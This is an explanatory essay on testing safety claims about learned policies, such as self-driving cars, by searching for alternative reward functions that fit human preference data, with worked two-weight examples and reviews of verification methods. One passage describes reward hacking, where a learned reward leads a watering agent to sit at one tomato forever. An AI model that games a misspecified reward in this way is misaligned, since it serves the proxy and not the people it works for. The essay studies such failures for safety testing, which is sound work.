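# Falsifying safety claims about learned policies by searching for an alternative model of human preferences

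## Safety claims about learned policies and what refutes them

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. A self-driving car's policy, for example, turns the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it into a steering angle and an acceleration. Engineers often obtain such rules by training on data instead of writing them by hand. When they call the result safe, they often mean safe relative to some model of what people want or of what people nearby will do. That model also comes from a limited amount of data. One can falsify such a claim by finding a different model of the same people that also fits the data and under which the claim is false.

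The method combines two older practices. Engineers who test aircraft and cars in simulation search for a disturbance, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, that makes the system violate a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the algorithms they use. Researchers in decision theory recommend plans to people whose preferences they know only roughly. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) judge a plan by the worst loss it could bring under any preferences that fit what the person has revealed so far, and they call the preferences that produce this loss the "adversarial reward function". The method here is very nearly a search for that function, with a learned policy in place of the plan.

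### Policies, rewards and loss

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, a model of choice over many steps. It lists the states the world can be in and the actions open to the system, and for each action in each state it gives the probability of every possible next state. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. A reward function assigns to each state a number, higher for what someone prefers more. A system that starts in state s0 and follows its policy passes through states s1, s2 and so on, and the return of that run is the sum

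R(s0) + γ·R(s1) + γ²·R(s2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chance enters through the world and sometimes through the policy too, so one compares policies by their expected return, the average over all the runs a policy might produce.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) defines policy loss as the expected return of the best possible policy minus the expected return of the policy under test, both measured under the same reward function. Its example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before letting the robot near a patient, the hospital would want a figure that the loss very probably does not exceed. If that figure were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

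Much of the work on this problem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable properties of a state. For a car, two features might be the progress it makes towards its destination and its closeness to other road users:

r = w1 × progress − w2 × closeness

The weights w1 and w2 then contain all the model's information about a person's preferences. A policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so an engineer can simulate the policy once, record the totals, and calculate its return under any weights. Assuming a weighted sum still leaves the model fairly general, because a feature can itself be the output of a neural network, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*. But the list of features must be more or less complete, because no weights describe someone who cares a great deal about something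 missing from it.

The weights also need a fixed scale. Doubling both doubles every loss without changing the best policy, so anyone could meet or break a limit such as "loss at most 0.5" by rescaling the weights. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

### Where the reward function comes from

The rules of a board game specify the reward, but nobody can look up the reward for driving or lifting patients. Regan and Boutilier call the idea that it can be observed a "convenient fiction". People find it very hard to put numbers on how strong their preferences are, and they would have to do so for every state and action. They also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are. Researchers therefore infer the reward from information that is easier to obtain. The result, a preference model, can be a single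 reward function or a probability distribution over many.

The easiest material to collect is comparisons. A person sees two behaviours, A and B, and picks the better one. The modeller then assumes that such choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) credits to a paper by Bradley and Terry from 1952 and describes as the default for training reward models on human preferences:

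P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is one half. It is about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. When A and B are whole stretches of behaviour, r(A) is the sum of the rewards along the way. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the rule this way for reinforcement learning. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the answers people gave most probable.

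Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) shows that the rule depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy with no absolute zero, and that it should be tested on fresh comparisons and on the behaviour it leads to, without treating its raw score as an amount of anything. A safety claim should therefore concern a loss, which is a difference between the scores of two policies, rather than the score of one policy.

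According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the rule assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), that a single number can capture them, and that the answers are independent of one another and unaffected by the quirks of particular annotators. Real data often violate these assumptions.

The other main source is demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which a person's actions would have been good, usually assuming that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so.

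Neither source uniquely determines the reward function. Any given behaviour is optimal under infinitely many reward functions, including the one that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. More data helps only where the candidate functions make different predictions about it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent that waters tomatoes in a small grid. The true reward function counts each tomato once, on the first visit. After 1,800 comparisons, the agent had learned a reward function that counted every entry into a tomato square. In many of the pairs compared, the better run was the one with more visits to tomato squares, so both functions ranked the runs the same way. Yet the true function leads the agent to visit all the tomatoes, while the learned one leads it to stay at a single tomato forever.

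The plausible set consists of the reward functions that the evidence does not rule out. Where to draw its boundary is a hard question that needs separate treatment. For the definitions, it is enough that the set in practice contains many reward functions, including the learned one.

### The person as judge and the person as agent

A preference model can enter a safety claim in two quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

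In one role, the person is a judge. Their reward function defines what counts as good, and the policy is safe if it does well enough by that standard. Brown and colleagues use this role when they call a policy "ε-value aligned" if, in every state, its loss under the human's reward function is at most ε. If the policy drives a car, an alternative reward function changes the score its driving receives and the optimal policy it is compared with, but the car still drives the same route at the same speeds.

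In the other role, the person is someone the system has to deal with, and the reward is used to predict what they will do. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, consider a robot car that changes lanes expecting the driver beside it to maximise a reward function learned from human driving. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that predicts the actions of a person walking nearby, revises its beliefs about them as it watches, and computes the probability of a collision before it moves. In this role the standard of harm stays fixed, because a collision counts as harm whatever the other person wants. An alternative reward changes what the person does, and therefore the conditions under which the system carries out the same plan.

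The two-weight reward illustrates the second case. Suppose a human driver in the next lane can hold her speed, for a progress of 5 and a closeness of 4, or brake, for a progress of 3 and a closeness of 1. If the weights sum to 1, holding speed is worth 9·w1 − 4 to her and braking is worth 4·w1 − 1, so she brakes whenever w1 is below 0.6. A model with w1 = 0.5 predicts that she will brake, so the robot car pulls into her lane. If her w1 is really 0.65, she holds her speed. A modest error in the weight makes the prediction completely wrong, which is typical when the model predicts a person's action, because the action can switch at a threshold. A judge's verdict changes more gradually, because the loss of a fixed policy changes continuously with the weights.

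Corso and colleagues write a failure as f(x) ∉ ψ, where x is a sequence of disturbances from the environment, f is the process that turns x into a sequence of states, and ψ is the requirement that those states should satisfy. In this notation, giving the other driver a new reward produces a new x, while giving the judge a new reward changes only ψ.

A single car journey can involve people in both roles, as judges and as agents. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes human-robot interaction as a game in which each side has its own reward function and may not know the other's. In its driving example, the car has the same objective as its passenger, who is the judge. The human drivers around it are agents with different objectives, who want to reach their own destinations and respond to the car accordingly. Dragan also argues that the car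 should treat its own reward as uncertain, because people are bad at writing down what they want. On that view, the car's model of its passenger's preferences can be falsified as well as its model of the other drivers' preferences.

A single reward may not describe both how a person drives and how that person wants to be driven. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in 15 students, who drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's, and their own, without being told which was theirs. The researchers scored each style for defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car in front. On the whole, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs,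 but were often wrong about which one that was. The correlation between preferred style and supposed own style was 0.86, while the correlation between supposed and actual own style was only 0.40, and on each task between 46% and 67% of the students failed to recognise their own driving.

Basu and colleagues tested fifteen students in a simulator with no sense of motion and offered only four driving styles, so their study does not measure what drivers in general want. But the direction of the result is enough to show that we can't assume people want to be driven the way they drive. A reward learned from people's driving is evidence of what they will do at the wheel, but it may be poor evidence of how they want to be driven. The reverse inference, from stated preferences to driving, is also uncertain. Sadigh and colleagues estimate how far a driver's true reward may lie from the learned one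 by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer, and they concede that the preferences people express may differ from the reward they would act on. They consider the answers a reasonable estimate for their purpose, and they may be right, but the result from Basu and colleagues gives some reason to check.

### The claim and its negation

With these pieces a safety claim has a definite form. Let π be the policy under test, P the plausible set and ε the largest loss that anyone is prepared to accept. For a person in the role of judge, the claim is:

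For every situation s and every reward function r in P, the loss of π in s under r is at most ε.

Its negation is:

There is a situation s and a reward function r in P such that the loss of π in s under r is greater than ε.

The falsification problem is to find a situation and a reward r in P for which the safety claim fails. Such a reward is called a falsifying reward, and a procedure that searches for one is called a falsifier. When the person is an agent, the claim is that, in every situation and for every r in P, the harm stays within the limit if the person acts to maximise r. A falsifying reward then leads the person to do something that the policy cannot handle, so the harm exceeds the limit.

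Both uses of "every" in the claim above are needed. Brown and Niekum's policy loss is an average over starting states, so a policy with a small average loss can still do badly from a rare starting state. The definition by Brown and colleagues requires a small loss in every state, but only for one given reward function, as if the human's values were already settled. Because they are not, the second "every" extends the requirement beyond one reward function.

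The claim must fix a policy before letting the reward vary. If the order were reversed, the claim would be that for every plausible reward there is a policy with a small loss. That is true of almost any system, and it offers no protection because the car has to drive before the right reward is known. Regan and Boutilier describe the proper order as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen it then picks the feasible reward that maximizes the loss. They call this largest loss the policy's maximum regret, and the safety claim holds exactly when the maximum regret is no greater than ε.

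Regan and Boutilier also explain why they measure a loss instead of looking for the reward under which the policy scores worst. Some rewards make every policy score badly, so a low score under one of them gives no information about the policy. A loss counts against a policy only where some other policy would have done better. Loss is defined relative to the best possible policy, which may be very hard to compute, but refuting the claim takes only one rival that beats π by more than ε, because the best policy does at least as well as that rival. A refutation in the judge's role therefore consists of a reward, a situation and a rival policy. A sceptic can check it without trusting the procedure that found it, by confirming that the reward belongs to P and comparing the two policies' expected returns. Supporting the claim is harder because it must hold for all the rewards and all the rivals,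 and failing to find a refutation does not prove that it does.

The claim is a safety property in the technical sense, which makes it easier to refute. Corso and colleagues contrast safety properties, which state that a bad event will not occur, with liveness properties, which state that a good event eventually will. One concrete counterexample refutes a safety property, but refuting a liveness property takes a formal argument, because the good event could still occur after any period of observation.

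There is a variant for people who would rather not commit themselves to a plausible set in advance. Instead of asking whether any reward in P breaks the claim, it asks how far one has to move from the learned reward before something does:

Find the smallest distance d such that some reward function at distance d from the learned one breaks the claim.

(Strictly, this is the limit of such distances, since there may be no closest one.) Sadigh and colleagues pose their driving problem in both ways. They search for a failure within a fixed bound δ on the gap between the learned and true rewards, and they also search for the value of δ at which failures begin. They observe that a large enough departure will typically produce a failure in any system, so the size of d matters, rather than the mere existence of a failure. The smallest departure that produces a failure is a margin of safety. Interpreting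 this margin requires an estimate of how wrong the learned reward is likely to be, which reintroduces the plausible set.

### A two-weight example

The car's reward from above can serve as a complete example, now with a passenger as the judge. Both weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so w2 = 1 − w1, and a single value of w1 between 0 and 1 describes each passenger the model can represent. A passenger in a hurry has a high w1, while one who dislikes being near other traffic has a low w1.

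The tested policy achieves, on its route, a progress of 10 and a closeness of 4. A more cautious policy achieves a progress of 6 and a closeness of 1. Their returns are

tested: 10·w1 − 4·(1 − w1) = 14·w1 − 4

cautious: 6·w1 − 1·(1 − w1) = 7·w1 − 1

and the loss of the tested policy against the cautious one is the second minus the first:

loss = (7·w1 − 1) − (14·w1 − 4) = 3 − 7·w1

A negative value means that the tested policy is ahead.

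Suppose the developers have learned the value w1 = 0.5. The tested policy then earns 3 and the cautious one 2.5, so there is no cause for concern under the developers' model. They also claim that the loss is at most 0.5 under every plausible reward.

What counts as plausible depends on the evidence, and here the evidence is one answer. A passenger compared a trip with a progress of 5 and a closeness of 2 to a trip with a progress of 3 and a closeness of 1, and preferred the former. If she answered according to her reward, then

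5·w1 − 2·(1 − w1) > 3·w1 − 1·(1 − w1)

which simplifies to 3·w1 > 1, so w1 is greater than 1/3. Brown and colleagues use the same step in any number of dimensions. Each comparison of two trajectories cuts the space of weights in half along a flat boundary, and the weights that survive all the cuts are the ones that agree with every answer. With one free weight the boundary is a point, and the plausible set is everything from 1/3 up to 1, without 1/3 itself.

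The developers' claim requires 3 − 7·w1 ≤ 0.5, so w1 must be at least 5/14, or about 0.357. But the plausible set includes weights down to about 0.333, so the claim fails for a narrow range of weights that are consistent with the passenger's answer. For example, w1 = 0.35 is in this range. With that weight, the tested policy earns 0.9 and the cautious policy earns 1.45. The loss is 0.55, which is above the 0.5 limit, so this weight gives a falsifying reward. Other policies may earn even more under these weights, but that could only make the true loss larger.

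If we search for the smallest departure, we find that failures begin once w1 falls from 0.5 to just under 0.357, a drop of about 0.143. A drop of up to 0.167 is consistent with the evidence. If failures had begun only after a larger drop than that, this pair of policies would have given no counterexample.

The counterexample shows that the developers claimed slightly more than they had grounds for, not that the tested policy is reckless. The loss stays below 2/3 throughout the plausible set, so this rival would not have refuted a claim with a limit of 2/3 instead of 0.5. The counterexample also does not establish that the passenger's true w1 is 0.35, only that her one answer is compatible with that value.

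A critic could instead object that the example treats the passenger's answer as a hard constraint, whereas the Bradley-Terry rule treats it as probabilistic. At w1 = 0.35, the two trips differ in reward by only 0.05, and the rule gives her a 51.2% chance of answering as she did. At w1 = 0.3, which the hard constraint excludes, the chance is still 47.5%. A single answer hardly separates the two values, so a softer boundary would extend the plausible set to lower values of w1 and admit worse falsifying rewards than this one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also uses comparisons to narrow a set of candidate rewards, but it allows for an unknown subset of the answers being false.

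### All rewards, most rewards and the average

The developers might reply that 0.35 is an unlikely value and amend their claim to say that the loss is at most 0.5 for 95% of plausible passengers. The falsifying reward refutes a claim about all rewards, but it does not refute the amended claim, because it may be among the 5% of exceptions that the claim allows. A claim about the average loss can also hold despite a bad case if enough good cases offset it.

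Suppose every value of w1 between 1/3 and 1 is equally probable. The claim fails in the strip from 1/3 to 5/14, which is 1/42 wide, in a plausible set 2/3 wide. The strip therefore holds about 3.6% of the probability, and the amended claim is true. The value at risk at the 95% level, meaning the loss that has a 95% probability of not being exceeded, is about 0.43. The average loss, counting it as zero wherever the tested policy is ahead, is about 0.05. The universal claim is therefore false, while two probabilistic claims about the same policy, using the same evidence and rival, are reassuring.

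Brown and Niekum argue for probabilistic claims because the worst case is often very unlikely. Their method draws many reward functions from a probability distribution conditioned on the demonstrations, computes the policy's loss under each, sorts the losses, and takes a value near the top as the bound, with a small allowance for sampling error. They compared this with a worst-case bound in a simulated highway task. The only demonstration was 100 steps of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything. They then used each bound to rank three policies: one that avoids other cars and prefers the right lane, one that stays on the road but ignores traffic, and one that aims at other cars.

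| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Aims at other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last, while the value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound assumes that the only feature that matters is the one on which the policy differs most from the demonstration. Here that feature is the choice of lane, because a car is in one lane or another more often than it collides.

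This is a strong result against that particular bound, but a weaker one against universal claims in general. The bound covers every set of weights of the right overall size, without using the demonstration to rule out implausible ones. A judge who cares only about lanes would be very unlikely to produce a demonstration that wanders between lanes and carefully avoids every car, so a claim about every reward in a sensibly chosen plausible set would not have covered that judge. The problem is therefore more the choice of set than the use of "every", and it can be fixed by specifying which rewards are plausible before searching for the worst of them.

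One advantage of universal claims is that they need no probabilities. Regan and Boutilier stress that a policy whose maximum regret is δ falls short of the best policy by no more than δ, whichever feasible reward is the true one, and that methods based on expected value need a prior distribution. In the two-weight example, the choice of prior can determine whether the 95% claim is true. If the developers had grounds to believe that w1 lies between 1/3 and 0.6, again with all values equally probable, the failing strip would hold about 8.9% of the probability instead of 3.6%, and the 95% claim would be false. The falsifying reward at 0.35 refutes the universal claim under either prior.

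A probabilistic claim, such as a 95% bound on a policy's loss, also depends on how reliable one assumes people are. Brown and Niekum's method has a setting for this assumption, which they tested in grid navigation with a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. The bounds were highly accurate at moderate values of the setting, but they were often below the true loss when the setting treated the demonstrator as close to perfect.

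A region of falsifying rewards refutes the developers' amended claim if it holds more than 5% of the probability. Corso and colleagues accordingly treat searching for a failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks with separate algorithms. The tasks are still somewhat related, because a judge's loss changes continuously with the weights, so a falsifying reward strictly inside the plausible set is surrounded by other falsifying rewards. The neighbourhood of w1 = 0.35 is therefore the obvious place to start measuring when testing the 95% version.

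## How falsification differs from verification

A single falsifying reward refutes a safety claim. Verifying the claim requires proving that the plausible set contains no such reward for any situation. Failing at one of these tasks does not mean succeeding at the other.

Take the two-weight car again, where w1 lies between 1/3 and 1 and the tested policy's loss against its cautious rival is 3 − 7·w1. Suppose these are the only two policies available. The developers can then prove the claim "loss at most 0.7" in one step. The loss falls as w1 rises, so they need to check only the lower end of the interval, where it approaches 3 − 7/3, or about 0.667. (If other policies were available, the proof would have to cover the best of them as well.)

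Now suppose the developers don't have the formula and can only pick a value of w1, run the simulator and read off the loss. The falsifying rewards for their original claim, "loss at most 0.5", fill the strip from 1/3 to 5/14, which is 1/28 of the interval. A uniform random draw misses the strip with probability 27/28, so this false claim would pass twenty independent tests with probability (27/28)^20, or about 48%. The true claim, "at most 0.7", would pass any number of tests, but the developers would still not have proved it, because they would know nothing about the values they had not tried.

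A failed search for a counterexample does not prove the 0.7 claim, but a single test does if the developers know that the loss never changes by more than 7 per unit of w1. At w1 = 1 the loss is −4, and the other end of the interval is 2/3 away, so the loss anywhere in the interval is at most −4 + 7 × 2/3, again about 0.667. With a cruder bound of 10 per unit, the same test would show only that the loss is at most about 2.67. The proof would then fail even though the claim is true, so a failed proof does not refute the claim.

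Verification needs some knowledge of how the system works, or at least of how much its behaviour can vary. Corso and colleagues call methods with access to the system's internals white-box methods. The main example, formal verification, represents the system as a mathematical model and considers every possible execution. It can therefore either find a failure or prove that none exists, but it often can't handle large systems. Black-box methods only feed the system inputs and observe its outputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that these methods give up formal guarantees so that they can scale, since white-box methods do not extend to the large neural networks that engineers use in practice.

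A successful falsifier produces a counterexample that anyone can rerun, whereas a successful verifier produces a proof. The proof holds for the mathematical model and applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual falsification competition in which teams search for inputs that make an executable model break a written requirement. For a model of an F-16's ground-avoidance system, the requirement is that the altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. Teams submit the inputs they find, and an organiser checks that each one breaks the requirement. A falsifier that runs out of budget without finding a counterexample provides no guarantee. *Part-X* (2021) calls such methods "best-effort" and identifies this lack of a guarantee as a major obstacle to using them for certification.

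### When a short test is a proof

Brown and colleagues found conditions under which a handful of questions is enough to prove that a robot is aligned. A falsifier fixes the policy and varies the human's reward function, whereas they fix the reward function and ask whether an unknown robot is ε-value aligned with it, meaning that the robot's loss is at most ε in every state. They want a test that, like a driving test, works for any robot. It should be the smallest set of questions that misaligned robots will rarely pass and aligned robots will rarely fail.

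The tester might ask for the robot's reward weights, the rewards it assigns to particular states, the returns it expects from states and actions, or its preference between two trajectories. Any of these can prove exact alignment (ε = 0) if the robot is rational, meaning it always takes actions that maximise its expected return under some reward function, and if that reward function is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's.

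To prove that a robot behaves optimally by the human's standard, the tester takes each state, pairs an action that is optimal by that standard with one that is not, and computes how their expected feature totals differ. The robot's weights must strictly favour the optimal action in every pair. Each requirement cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary, as the passenger's answer did, and a robot whose weights meet every requirement behaves optimally. If ties were allowed, a robot with all weights at zero would pass, even though it rates every action as optimal and might do anything.

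In the two-weight car example, the tester only needs to ask the robot which of two trips it prefers, and doesn't need to find its exact weight. The first trip has a progress of 10 and a closeness of 4, and the second has a progress of 6 and a closeness of 1. A passenger with w1 = 0.5 prefers the first. A rational robot makes the same choice if 4·w1 − 3·(1 − w1) > 0, that is, if its own w1 is above 3/7.

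Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions are enough to verify a robot's alignment in every environment with the same states and the same human reward, if the tester can design the test environments and see the robot's whole policy in each. In both test environments, the robot can stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the human's reward for some state is 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In the first environment, the gamble leads to the best state with a probability slightly below 0.6, so a robot with the human's values stays. In the second, the probability is slightly above 0.6, so it gambles. If a robot stays in every state between the best and the worst in the first environment, and gambles in all of them in the second, it must value every state nearly as the human does. For a loss limit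 of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the two probabilities in this example are 0.5875 and 0.6125.

Assuming that the robot is rational, like the earlier bound on the slope, lets the tester infer what the robot will do in situations outside the test. The proof fails without this assumption. Brown and colleagues show that if the tester can only observe actions and assumes nothing about the policy, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. A robot that takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state still has about a 5% chance of taking 300 good actions in a row there. Tests that rely only on such observations can therefore refute alignment, by finding a bad action, but cannot prove it.

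It is unclear how many learned policies meet the conditions. A neural network that drives well may not maximise any weighted sum of features that a person would recognise, and a robot that answers questions about trajectories may not act according to its answers. The test also depends on where the human's reward comes from. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues inferred it from comparisons and used it to build the test. With simulated humans, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In an initial pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. One pilot doesn't establish the size of the gap, but some gap is to be expected, because a test built from an inferred reward checks for agreement with that reward. A robot can therefore pass the test and still serve the person badly.

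### The argument from a failed search

Most policies come without such helpful structure, and developers who have searched hard and found nothing will still want to draw some conclusion. The inference from "no falsifying reward was found" to "the policy is safe" needs four premises:

1. The search was complete: if the plausible set contained a falsifying reward, the search would have found it.
2. The plausible set contains the true reward.
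3. The simulator is right: the losses and harms it computes are the ones that would really occur.
4. The formal claim says what people mean by "safe".

When a search finds no counterexample, concluding that the safety claim holds requires assuming that the search was complete and that the plausible set of preference models, the simulator and the wording of the claim are adequate. Verification removes only the first assumption and depends just as heavily on the others. A developer who distrusts the simulator therefore gains little by replacing a search in it with a proof about it.

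A search may be incomplete because it can easily miss a small region, as in the example of the twenty random draws. The developers could space their tests evenly instead. If they divide the interval from 1/3 to 1 into twenty equal cells and test the middle of each, their lowest value is exactly 0.35, which is a falsifying reward. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage that generalise this idea. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in the search space that contains no tested point. But even spacing becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With ten free weights instead of one, the same spacing takes 20^10 tests, about ten trillion, even without varying the traffic.

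The premise that the plausible set contains the true reward may be false, because the person may care about something that the features leave out. Enlarging the set can address this, but it makes every claim harder to uphold. How far to enlarge it depends more on which rewards are plausible than on the search.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that tests in simulation can underestimate risk because both the simulated system and its simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. When those surroundings include people, they depend on a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, and people don't maximise anything perfectly. The best remedy is to run some of the same situations on real roads, measure the discrepancy, and add it to the estimated risk. This is slow and expensive, and real data are hardest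 to get for the rarest situations, which matter most.

A system can meet a safety claim as worded and still be unsafe, and more testing doesn't fix this. Corso and colleagues distinguish verification, which proves that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which ensures that it serves its purpose where it will operate. One of their sample requirements for aircraft is that two planes never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Two planes that repeatedly pass 510 feet apart horizontally meet this requirement, but few passengers would call that safe. One defence of formal claims is that critics can dispute a written threshold by pointing to such cases and demanding a stricter number, whereas "safe" in ordinary language lets everyone assume their own threshold. A claim about loss under a person's own reward function leaves less room for a mismatch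 between meeting the claim and being safe, but somebody still has to choose the limit on the loss.

### What independent draws add

Random sampling can partly replace the assumption that the search was complete. Suppose the developers draw reward functions independently from a fixed probability distribution over the plausible set and test the policy under each. If each draw has probability p of falsifying the safety claim, then N draws all fail to falsify it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 4.9% for p = 1% and N = 300. So if 300 draws produce no failure, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%. The 95% describes the procedure, in which a policy that fails under 1% or more of the distribution would pass all 300 tests at most about one time in twenty.

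For small p, the number of clean draws needed at this level of confidence is roughly 3/p. Twenty clean draws put the limit at about 14%, so they can't rule out the falsifying strip in the two-weight example, which holds only 3.6%. Three hundred draws would almost certainly have hit it. He and colleagues cite thresholds for large-scale deployment of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Supporting these thresholds with clean draws alone would take about 30,000 items and 3 billion flight hours.

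The number of draws needed also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the relevant probability is at most 2·exp(−2Np²). For 300 draws and p = 1% this is about 1.88, and a bound above 1 doesn't constrain a probability. The developers would need about 18,400 clean draws to reach 95% confidence with this bound. The simpler formula does better because it uses the fact that there were no failures.

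Such a bound applies only to the distribution that was sampled. If the developers draw w1 uniformly but most of their customers have weights close to 1/3, the failure probability among customers could be far above the bound. The bound also does not verify the universal claim.

An adaptive search gives no such bound, even if it runs the simulator just as often. Falsifiers usually choose each test based on earlier results, moving towards rewards and situations in which the policy did worse. The formula (1 − p)^N multiplies the chances of N separate misses, which is valid only if the draws are independent and come from the distribution in question. An adaptive search may run 290 of its 300 tests around one unpromising peak in the loss. In the extreme case, if it draws one point and tests it 300 times, the chance of missing a region with 1% of the probability is 99%, not the 4.9% that the formula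 gives.

When the aim is to find a failure, an adaptive search will often succeed much sooner than random draws. If a method has exposed failures in similar systems but finds none in this one, that is real evidence for the safety claim, though it is hard to quantify.

Some methods offer some of the benefits of both falsification and verification. In importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues review, the tester draws from a distribution that makes failures more common, then weights each observed failure by the ratio of its real probability to its probability under that distribution. The tester must know both probabilities, and the biased distribution must give every possible failure a nonzero probability. If a few draws carry very large weights, the estimate becomes unreliable. *Part-X* proposes an adaptive algorithm that estimates a bound on the probability that falsifying behaviours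 exist and marks the regions where they may lie. Its test problems include the F-16 model.

### Model checking backed by a search

Another way to combine the two approaches is to verify a simplified version of the policy and search where the simplification is weak. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) group similar states from recorded runs of a policy into clusters, then draw a graph whose arrows show the estimated probability of moving from one cluster to another. The program Storm checks whether the graph meets a requirement such as "with probability at least p, the policy reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state". If it does not, Storm returns a path that leads to failure.

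If Storm finds nothing, Le and colleagues do not conclude that the policy is safe, because the recordings may lack runs in which it fails. They then search for violations by running the policy from the states with the highest estimated risk. The search measures how unfamiliar each state is by how much the outputs of five neural networks differ. If a state is familiar, the search alters it in the direction that makes the policy's value estimates less accurate, and it records a violation when a learned risk estimate passes a threshold.

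Le and colleagues tested this on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated diabetic patient who needs insulin. For the comparison, they ran the search even where Storm had already found violations. Storm found between 5 and 11 per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. On the insulin task, a rival method, DRLFuzz, found the most, with 100, but its violations were much closer to the recorded data. The results depended heavily on the quality of the graph. When they grouped the states with a standard clustering method instead, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks.

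Le and colleagues then repaired the policies by adding a shield, which hands control to a cautious fallback policy whenever the estimated risk of an action is too high. With the shield on, the model checker Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. A developer who relied on Storm alone would have approved both shielded policies.

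The counts call for caution because a violation here is a state that a learned risk estimate flags, which need not be a collision. The search also alters states directly, so it may produce some that the policy could never reach. Le and colleagues treat distance from the recorded data as a sign of novelty, but an impossible state would be distant too. They also hold that a violation found by Storm proves that the policy is unsafe, which seems too strong because the graph is only an approximation. In Maze, the graph matched the policy's action in just 51% of the clusters, so the policy may never take a path found in the graph. Testing the path on the real policy would settle whether it does.

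Le and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the probability of missing a violation by a chosen δ. It assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a cluster that the method has flagged as risky, that the risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error everywhere, and that the networks recognise unfamiliar states except with probability δ. Together, these come close to assuming that the search is complete. The bound does not depend on the number of episodes, whereas the strength of the sampling bound comes entirely from the number of draws.

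### Proving a probability instead of an absolute

He et al. argue that absolute proof of safety is the wrong goal for robots, cars and other physical AI systems. The computing time needed to prove a car safe in every possible scenario can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The usual remedy is to verify a simplified model that allows more behaviors than the real system, but this makes the result too pessimistic to be of much use. Ordinary testing is feasible but doesn't prove that the system is safe. They propose proving that the probability of failure in operation, called the residual risk, is below a threshold θ, then lowering θ as the system improves.

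Their plan uses verification where it works. The developers pick a region of scenarios simple enough for a formal proof and prove that no failure occurs there. For everything outside the region, they need to show that

observed failure rate + sampling error + error in the model of the system + error in the model of its surroundings < θ

The arithmetic of independent draws controls only the sampling error. The other two errors measure how wrong the simulator may be, whereas testers otherwise tend to assume, without saying so, that it is right. A wrong reward function for a human driver in the next lane counts as an error in modelling the surroundings. He and colleagues suggest that where people's behaviour depends strongly on what the system does, testers can assume people will do the worst they might reasonably do. This is close to searching a set of plausible reward functions for the worst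 one.

The case against absolute proof is persuasive for systems of this size. The case for proving probabilistic safety instead is less complete, because the inequality depends on bounds for the two modelling errors, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are still difficult to calculate and control. Until someone can bound them for a real car in real traffic, a proof of probabilistic safety will rely on an unproved figure for the simulator.

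What a failure rate means for passengers can also depend on what the developers sample. If they sample traffic scenarios, a rate of 1% may mean that every passenger has an occasional bad trip. If they sample passengers' reward functions, it may mean that one passenger in a hundred would object to the driving on every trip.

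## A worked case: a self-driving car and a driver with slightly different preferences

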